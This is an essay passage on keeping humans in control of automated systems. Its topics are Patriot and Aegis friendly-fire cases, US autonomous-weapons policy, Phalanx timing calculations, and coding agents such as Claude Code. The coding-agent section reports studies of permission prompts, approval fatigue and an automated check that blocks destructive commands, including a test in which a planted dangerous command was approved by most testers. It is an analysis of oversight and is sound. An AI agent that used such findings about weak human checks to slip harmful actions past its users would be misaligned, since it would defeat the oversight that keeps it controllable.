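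Nobody found out how much the rule would have weakened missile defense, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to engage. The batteries did not fire again, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. Before the rule, they had engaged nine missiles, none of which caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. Under a rule that protected aircrews, some of those missiles might have got through.

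The Air Force responded to a failure to identify friendly aircraft by withdrawing authority to engage ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant, by contrast, distrusted only the faulty component. The Air Force's broader restriction could have been a reasonable precaution, since a Patriot battery had shot down the F/A-18 because of a false ballistic missile track. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still kept authority over Patriot shots.

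The Army also added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews how to query the computer's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and crews still changed jobs too often to become expert. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation had described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and requiring consent for each target does not give crews more time to decide in that minute.

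### Eleven engagements or twelve

Published counts of Patriot's engagements in 2003 differ. In 2007 and 2011, Hawley reported 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which means 18 per cent were errors. In 2017, he mistakenly called all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

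Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, but the third is the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board also lists three incidents, but makes clear that the aircraft fired on Patriot in that one. Excluding that incident leaves two out of 11, which is a better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

The nine missile engagements are less disputed. The Defense Science Board calls eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a military spokesperson who said Patriot destroyed nine missiles and did not engage six others because of where they were expected to land.

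Even 18 per cent is a poor measure of how dangerous Patriot was to a particular aircraft. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles that needed interception and Patriot had made the same two errors, just as many airmen would have died, but the share would have been about 2 per cent.

### Who took the blame

The two investigations treated the people involved differently. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case, concluding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement, arguing that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch.

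Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He considered the board's finding a clear case of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how obvious it was beforehand. The crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. He also doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

His objection is strong about the automatic launch, because the director's order had an effect he did not intend. But the director was arguably responsible for knowing what mode the batteries were in. NBC News also reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary did not list those procedures, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the violations were. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," according to a press report in the AI Incident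 Database.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators can become a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest to a system's failure absorbs the blame, even though she only partly controlled the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The F/A-18 case fits fairly well. Standby made the tactical director the last person to act before the launch, so the attempt to return control to people also gave investigators someone to hold responsible. The Tornado case fits less well, because the American investigation cleared the crew and the British one criticised the computer's criteria, the rules and the training.

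Fear of blame can make an operator keep control or defer to the machine, depending on which mistake she would have to answer for. Under the Patriot crews' rules of engagement, it favours deferring. Suppose the computer reports an incoming missile. If she fires and hits a friendly aircraft, the rules may protect her, as they protected the crew that shot down the Tornado. If she holds fire and the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft, she may get no credit, because nothing happens. If it is a missile, people may die, and she will have to explain why she overruled the computer.

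An operator who expects a reprimand for failing to stop a shot has more reason to hold fire or pass the decision to someone more senior. This is only an inference for Patriot crews, because investigators attributed their behaviour to training and culture, not fear of punishment. Airline pilots, by contrast, have a reason to follow the automation, since US guidance makes them responsible for separation from other aircraft if they do not respond to a collision advisory.

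### The Navy's Aegis practice

The US Navy has long defended its ships with a similar system, Aegis. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to find out how an organisation influences operators' reliance on automation.

| Function | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks automatically | One automatic identification mode | Three sets of rules that sailors can activate separately |
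| Consent before firing | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" setting |
| Firing unless someone stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" setting |
| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement by default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help to identify each track |

Navy sailors can identify tracks by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might malfunction and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to the unidentified contact. It also said that the sailors on watch were responsible. But if time was short and they got no correct IFF reply, the manual told them to assume the contact was hostile. A Navy crew following that advice might have fired at the Tornado too.

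Close human involvement did not prevent the Navy's worst Aegis accident either. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and the decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew misread the data and reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had relied on a computer that was wrong.

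After 2003, the Army moved towards the Navy's practice. It had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run engagements safely, and it tested a fire coordination centre that would control Patriot's shots from the battalion command post. Hawley compares this centre to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. But in tests of the centre with new software, the crews were poorly trained, and simulated friendly-fire incidents were still too frequent.

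Training remains a problem for the Navy as well. An investigation into how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed (Seck 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

Kahn and colleagues show convincingly that two services can use similar machines very differently. But a few accidents in different wars cannot show which practice is safer, especially because a ship and a battery face different traffic and have different numbers of people on watch.

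### Whether the fault lay in how the Army bought software

Ding offers a rival explanation that puts less weight on crews and commanders. He traces the accidents to the way the US military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements, then a contractor designs, builds and tests the product in sequence. Operators get little chance to try it until it is nearly finished, when major changes are slow and expensive. The Army then fields it and expects crews to compensate for its flaws.

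Some of the Patriot evidence supports him. Tests had shown that the computer might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers had not fixed the problem and the Army had not covered it in training. The encrypted IFF system had also performed poorly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had got it properly fixed. Commanders resorted to standby partly because the software gave them no good way to combine automatic tracking with human consent.

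The Vincennes provides a more specific link between design and error. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, urged his employer to display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The company did not, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings. The crew then misjudged whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, though they may have confused it with another aircraft after the computer reassigned its track number.

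Procurement is less convincing as a full explanation, because it does not account for the tactical director's order or the Army's decision to make automatic mode the default after earlier guidance had advised against it. Training might also have helped, since a crew trained to recognise false alarms might have waited. Ding argues that more experienced operators could hardly have reduced the risk because they had so little time and information. But the British investigation he cites estimated that the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and it concluded that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft.

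His choice of cases makes it hard to judge how much procurement matters. He examines three accidents with software that contractors developed by the waterfall method, and one success with software that the Air Force developed through constant feedback from users. The Air Force tool scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which was urgent work but did not require anyone to decide within seconds whether to fire. A stronger test would include waterfall systems that worked well. Patriot partly fits that description, because the software that misidentified two friendly aircraft also helped crews engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

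## Weapons rules for attacks too fast for people

After Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Army gave crews a way to approve each shot, but some attacks come too fast for that. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the US rules for weapons that can choose their own targets. It requires human judgment over the use of force, but not human approval of every shot. It also exempts some weapons from an extra review if they defend people against sudden or massed attacks.

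### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). A weapon in veto mode therefore counts as autonomous even while an operator watches it, because it fires if she does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

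The Department of Defense requires designers of both types to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. Its directive does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for a decision. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It argues for emphasising the judgment people exercise when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. On that view, a captain who switches a gun to automatic has already exercised judgment over the shots it will fire. This advance delegation works only as well as she can foresee what the gun will encounter.

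The armed forces must test these weapons against realistic opponents who try to defeat them. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Controls like these might have prevented the 2003 launch that followed an order only to ready the launchers.

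Autonomous weapons also need senior review, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

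The directive waives this review for operator-supervised weapons used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defence can handle. The exception has several limits:

- An operator has to supervise the weapon.
- It may select only materiel targets, meaning objects such as missiles or drones.
- It must defend an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, although the weapon itself can be elsewhere on a network.
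- Officials have to document that the intended use qualifies, before development and again before fielding.

The exception removes only the senior review. The requirements for testing, human judgment and compliance with the law of war still apply. An offensive weapon cannot qualify, however quickly it has to act. The exception is limited to materiel targets, but these include crewed aircraft, so a mistake by the system could still kill people.

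In 2012, the Department of Defense worded the exception differently, referring to "manned" installations and platforms and explicitly ruling out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 edition also has a separate waiver for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. An operator must still supervise, but the attack does not have to be time-critical or massed, so a shortage of time isn't the only ground for avoiding the review.

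### The revision ordered in 2026

The 2023 rules may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and keeps commanders accountable for its use, but it does not mention the exception for time-critical attacks.

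The deadline fell in early September. At the end of that month, the Pentagon had still not published a new version, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of Washington Post reporting, *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027.

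Senator Ruben Gallego objected to revising the directive quickly. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Gallego (2026) said this might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident.

Members of Congress want to influence the revision too. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft, a less detailed House version that defers more to the Pentagon, and uncertain prospects for final passage. The House version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would matter because the current directive covers weapons, but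 AI can also propose targets that people then attack with ordinary weapons.

International talks have not produced a binding rule. At United Nations negotiations in September 2026, the United States and Russia had a clause removed that would have required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack, Adevărul reports. In November, countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals that could end up voluntary. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

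### A ship under missile attack

The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun, may have to fire before a person can approve. US Navy ships have carried it since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for targets, identifies those that threaten the ship, fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The crew can also set it to wait for an operator's order to fire.

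Suppose the gun's radar detects a missile 6,000 metres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second. The missile will hit the ship in 20 seconds. Assume the gun is effective from 1,500 metres and must destroy the missile before it comes within 500 metres, because debris from a closer hit would still strike the ship. The missile crosses that zone between 15.0 and 18.3 seconds after detection. If destroying it takes 2 seconds, the gun must open fire by 16.3 seconds.

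Suppose the computer needs 2 seconds to propose a shot, and an operator then needs 9 to notice, understand, decide and press the button. She approves at 11 seconds, before the missile is in range, so consent mode works against this one missile.

A faster missile, travelling at 500 metres a second, would hit the ship in 12 seconds, and the gun would have to open fire at 9 seconds. Automatic mode would be just fast enough, but the operator's approval would come 2 seconds late.

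Several slower missiles can defeat her too. Suppose four of the first type arrive 3 seconds apart, and the gun needs 1 second to swing from each to the next. In automatic mode, it destroys all four. If one operator has to approve every shot, she falls behind at the second missile:

| Missile | Operator approves | Gun must open fire by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 s | 16.3 s | In time |
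| Second | 20 s | 19.3 s | 0.7 s late |
| Third | 29 s | 22.3 s | 6.7 s late |
| Fourth | 38 s | 25.3 s | 12.7 s late |

For a longer series of n missiles at this spacing, the most time she can spend on each approval is:

3 + 11.3 ÷ n seconds

That is 14.3 seconds for one missile, 5.8 for four and 3.6 for twenty. As the number grows, the limit approaches 3 seconds, the interval between missiles, because her head start is spread over more of them. An attacker can therefore overwhelm the operator by adding missiles, without making any of them faster.

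If all four missiles arrived at the same time, automatic mode would not save the ship either. The gun would need 5 seconds to destroy two missiles, including the time to swing from one to the other, but they would cross its zone in 3.3 seconds. The ship would need more guns or longer-range interceptors. With four guns, automatic mode could stop all four missiles, while one operator approving each shot could still stop only one.

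A veto gives the operator little more influence over individual shots. She has time to examine only one target before the gun opens fire, so she cannot check each one during a massed attack. She can only supervise the gun's mode, for example by switching the gun off if she knows that friendly aircraft are nearby. An "operator-supervised" weapon may therefore let a person decide whether to keep defending the ship but give them almost no say over what the gun shoots at.

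Earlier detection would give her more time. The curve of the Earth hides a low missile from the ship's radar until it comes within roughly:

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea could detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away, or 92 seconds before impact. If the ship's main radar reliably did so, the operator could approve nine shots in time instead of one, even if all the missiles came together. In practice, rough seas and coastlines make low missiles harder to detect. A captain might also use the extra minute differently, by checking for friendly aircraft and then switching the guns to automatic.

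Automatic guns can also hit the wrong target. During an exercise in 1996, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down a US Navy aircraft towing the practice target. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Why people keep the decision on nuclear launch

A government that detects a nuclear attack is also short of time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and detecting it, checking the warning and reaching a leader use up much of that. Even so, in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, and it leaves open how far AI may shape the warning that a leader receives.

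On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computer signalled a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

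Petrov had minutes to compare the warning with other evidence, while the ship's operator has seconds and sees only what her radar shows. One correct decision does not prove people judge such warnings well, and a false alarm showing hundreds of missiles might have convinced him. But a rule to launch weapons automatically on the satellite warning would have started a war.

The other difference is the cost of a false alarm. Acting on an alarm makes sense if:

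chance the attack is real > F ÷ (F + M)

F is the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M is the loss from failing to act on a real attack. Suppose an unnecessary burst from the ship's gun causes a loss of 1 unit and failing to stop a missile causes a loss of 1,000. The gun should fire if the chance of a real missile is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If the target might be a crewed aircraft and F is 50 units, the threshold rises to nearly 5 per cent.

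For nuclear weapons, unlike the gun, launching at a false alarm is worse than waiting during a real attack. The gun stops the missile it fires at, but retaliation does not stop missiles already on their way. Waiting risks losing some weapons and the means to command them, though submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate. Launching at a false alarm could start the war that the weapons exist to deter. If that mistake is 1,000 times worse than waiting during a real attack, a government should launch only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the attack is real.

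An alarm alone will rarely provide that certainty. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack is expected once every thousand years. Only one alarm in 101 would be real. The figures are invented, but Parasuraman and Riley describe the same effect in ordinary alarms for rare dangers. A shortage of time therefore favours automatic action only if acting works and a mistake would do little harm by comparison.

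### What Ukraine delegates, and why

Ukraine uses autonomy for several reasons, including speed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack could cause more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. This use of autonomy resembles the American exception, and the usual targets have nobody aboard. The article gives no figures for how often Octopus would attack the wrong aircraft.

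Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds, which is enough time for a pilot to steer it to a target she has already chosen. Reaction time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for handing over control. Jamming is a better explanation, because the pilot cannot steer without a radio link. According to The Cipher Brief, most Ukrainian autonomy helps drones with final guidance, flying through jamming or avoiding collisions, and does not choose targets independently.

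Unreliable communications raise a separate question from speed, which is what a drone may do if its link fails after a pilot has chosen a target. It could finish the pilot's attack or look for another target. Under the 2012 US directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms were not allowed to select targets that no authorised operator had chosen if communications failed. The policy section of the 2023 edition does not repeat this rule.

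Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Its front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Commanders have responded partly by using remotely controlled robots. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people operated them from safe locations and kept control of decisions. Ukraine's defence minister wants drones to be fully autonomous eventually, which would also reduce the number of operators needed.

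| Reason for autonomy | Example | Could a person decide in time? | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Intercepting massed drones | Often not for each one | Earlier detection |
| Jamming | Guidance in the last 500 metres | Yes, if the link worked | A more robust link |
| Scarce crews | Replacing drone operators | Yes, if there were enough people | Remote control or more operators |

When software produces many targets, it can be hard to tell whether reviewers have too little time or there are too few of them. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that analyses drone and camera images, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. If each review took 5 minutes, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. People still validate targets before a strike, but they do not need to review those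 they do not plan to attack.

More reviewers could clear the Avengers backlog, but they would not help an operator who has 9 seconds to assess a single missile approaching the ship. An army short of soldiers may not have enough reviewers, though. If it gives them less time per target to get through the same number of targets, exhausted staff may approve whatever the software recommends. The Cipher Brief warns of this risk but does not measure how often Ukrainian reviewers reject a target, or how often they are right.

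### The Iran war and the approval button

The same worry arose in Congress in September 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She said AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

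More than 120 House Democrats have asked whether the US military used AI, including its Maven Smart System, to identify the target in the deadliest known error of the Iran war. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and nobody has publicly established that AI played a part.

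The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. It had its own website by the time of the strike. If the military mistook the school for part of the base because its information was outdated, a slower check might have caught the error. A building can't move, so the target itself gave no reason to rush, though commanders may have wanted to hit many sites at once before Iran could respond.

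Outsiders cannot easily measure whether AI made targeting better or worse. At the hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked whether the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He also noted that AI can help people check intelligence and spot changes in images. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department's programme to reduce civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, proposed that the Pentagon say in its annual report on civilian casualties whether AI was involved.

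People can also make serious mistakes without AI. In March 2026, the United States lost F-15s over Kuwait, reportedly to a crewed fighter. Its pilot would have been closer to the F-15s than an officer approving attacks from a distant screen, but people under pressure can still misidentify an aircraft.

An example from the hearing supports leaving the decision to a person even when there is little time. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system trained to detect gunfire might have missed the panic that Ellison saw.

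### A handicap, or a deadline of one's own making

The case of a ship under missile attack supports people who regard human approval as a disadvantage. If one navy's guns need approval and its opponent's do not, the opponent can win by sending one more missile than an operator can approve shooting down. Cheap drones make this easier, and some attack drones cost only $400, according to The Cipher Brief. Approval could still be worth the delay if it caught enough errors, but an operator with 3 seconds per target can hardly catch any. Her side would lose the ship without protecting anyone from a mistaken shot. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people even made decisions worse by overruling a more accurate machine.

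American military planners have extended this argument beyond defence. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The guidance anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. However, the directive's exception covers weapons that do select and engage targets, so the official may have meant only AI and not older automation such as Phalanx.

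Critics of faster targeting can accept automated defenses on a ship and still reject the wider argument that time pressure justifies automation. An incoming missile limits how long the ship's crew has to respond, but commanders who choose which buildings to attack, and how many a day, largely set their own deadlines. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy listed fast "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) among its aims, according to Military Times. If commanders let software set the pace without adding reviewers, they create the shortage of time that later seems to justify removing the reviewers. Meanwhile, the person who presses the button remains formally responsible for decisions she had no time to make.

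This criticism has to take competition between armies into account. If an enemy finds and attacks artillery within minutes, a commander who takes an hour to approve each strike may lose her own guns first. Neither side can safely slow down unless the other does too, which is one reason for an international rule. Even so, the enemy's speed makes only some strikes urgent, and a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow can wait for a second opinion.

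A strike on a mobile missile launcher is harder to judge. Suppose a drone finds one that may drive away in 4 minutes, and a proper check takes 6. The launcher's crew has set the deadline, as with an incoming missile, but the result of not firing is less certain. The launcher may escape and attack later, or somebody may find it again. It may also be a civilian lorry. The American exception does not cover this strike, because attacking a distant launcher is not local defence. An autonomous weapon designed for such a strike would need the full senior review. If the weapon were semi-autonomous, an operator would have to select the target without enough time to check it properly.

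## Software developers and coding agents: approval, backlog and withdrawn permissions

Software developers rarely have to make decisions in seconds, unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, but many still let coding agents work without approving each step. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do programming tasks by reading and changing files and running commands on the developer's computer. Much of the public evidence on how developers supervise these agents is about Claude Code and comes from Anthropic, the AI company that sells it.

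### How the agent asks for permission

Until August 2026, Claude Code ran in consent mode unless the user changed its settings. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). It could read and search files without asking. An agent fixing a bug could therefore look through the whole project, but it stopped for approval before editing a line and again before running the tests.

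Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Suppose an approval prompt appears every 2 minutes, or 600 times a week. A user who glances at each one for 3 seconds and presses "yes" spends half an hour a week on approvals. If she takes 20 seconds to work out what each command would do, she spends 3 hours and 20 minutes. The agent also waits for her answer, so a prompt that appears just after she leaves for lunch can stop the work for an hour.

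She can avoid some prompts by giving standing permission for a type of command. A narrow rule might let the agent run a program that tidies the layout of code. A broad rule might let it run any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere. Both rules delegate authority in advance, but with the broad one she can hardly foresee what she has approved.

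| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to run a command | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | It waits for her answer | Refuse beforehand |
| Standing rule | It runs the command if the rule covers it | Interrupt |
| Auto mode | An automated check allows or blocks the command | Interrupt |
| Bypass mode | It runs the command | Interrupt |

The last three settings leave the developer with a veto, but it only helps if she has time to use it. A command that deletes a folder in half a second is fully automatic if she needs 3 seconds to notice and interrupt it. When the agent spends 20 minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, she has plenty of time to stop it and can usually restore the earlier version.

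### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. The researchers grouped usage by how many sessions each user had completed, and included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. They counted the sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval, and measured interruptions as a share of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

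Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for those with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have moved from consent to veto but still actively monitor the agent.

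The usage logs are consistent with that reading, but they cannot show whether anyone was watching, because a turn without an interruption looks the same whether the user read every line or was away from the screen. The interruption rates also leave out objections that users made by refusing a prompt, so experienced users may not object more often overall.

Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3 per cent of turns.

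Experienced users may also differ from new users in ways other than experience. Someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked the tool would have left long before that. Part of the increase in automatic approval may therefore come from their leaving, and part from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

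Usage by Anthropic's own staff provides some evidence that better performance encouraged delegation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits the pasteurisation experiments, in which operators used automation more when they trusted it more. However, the two changes only coincided, and the staff were also gaining experience, which may explain some of the fall in interventions.

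### Trust or tiredness

Users might also switch off permission prompts because they are tired of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the share at 97 per cent.

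A high approval rate does not prove that people approve carelessly, because nearly all the commands may be safe. If 10 in every 10,000 commands were dangerous, a user who checked every command and refused only those 10 would approve 99.9 per cent, which is more than real users do.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. It takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but users can also reject a safe plan because they want the program built differently, and they have little reason to reject a request to run the tests.

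A more direct test of attention had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers had refused only 6 of the commands it let through, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the number blocked to 943.

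Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This supports the idea that repeated prompts wear people down, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Trust could also explain the decline, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row has reason to expect another.

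Fatigue cannot explain most of the errors, because 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may not have understood it, or they may not have cared because they were not working on their own projects. Developers protecting their own code would probably refuse more often. The test counted only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the automated check would block harmless ones. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers leave its product running for longer.

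Users' settings suggest that many find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. About 62 per cent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. A user might choose these settings because she trusted the agent enough to move to a veto, or because she distrusted it but could no longer tolerate the interruptions.

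The number of steps in a task also affects how much people delegate. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. A developer may therefore delegate more on a long task without trusting the agent more or being tired of approving its actions.

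Both readings are probably right about different users, or about the same user at different times. The study of experience shows a gradual increase over hundreds of sessions, which trust explains better than fatigue within a single session. The tester study shows that approval can be a poor safeguard even while it is switched on. It is still unknown how well people catch dangerous actions after they switch to a veto. Comparing how often they notice a planted error under approval and under a veto would help answer this.

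Future figures on automatic approval will be a weaker guide to what users want, because auto mode is becoming the default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans, unless the user or an administrator had set something else. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. In auto mode, a check blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if it cannot make progress. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

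### A backlog without a deadline

Approving commands is only the first check on an agent's work. Developers usually submit finished changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. A colleague reviews it, and someone then merges or closes it. The review can wait until tomorrow, but delays add up when agents produce changes faster than people can review them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests submitted per active developer more than doubled, from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

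The researchers attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that using AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. That figure is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

Reviewers had to deal with the full increase in pull requests, whatever its cause. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, which put them under pressure.

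Suppose ten pull requests arrive each day at a team with two reviewers, who each have 3 hours a day for reviewing. A careful review takes 30 minutes. The time they can spend on each one is:

2 reviewers × 180 minutes ÷ 10 pull requests = 36 minutes

They have 6 minutes to spare on each. Then the team adopts coding agents, and 31 pull requests arrive each day for three reviewers:

3 reviewers × 180 minutes ÷ 31 pull requests ≈ 17 minutes

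If they still spend 30 minutes on each, they finish 18 a day and leave 13. After ten working days, 130 are waiting, and a new one waits more than seven days.

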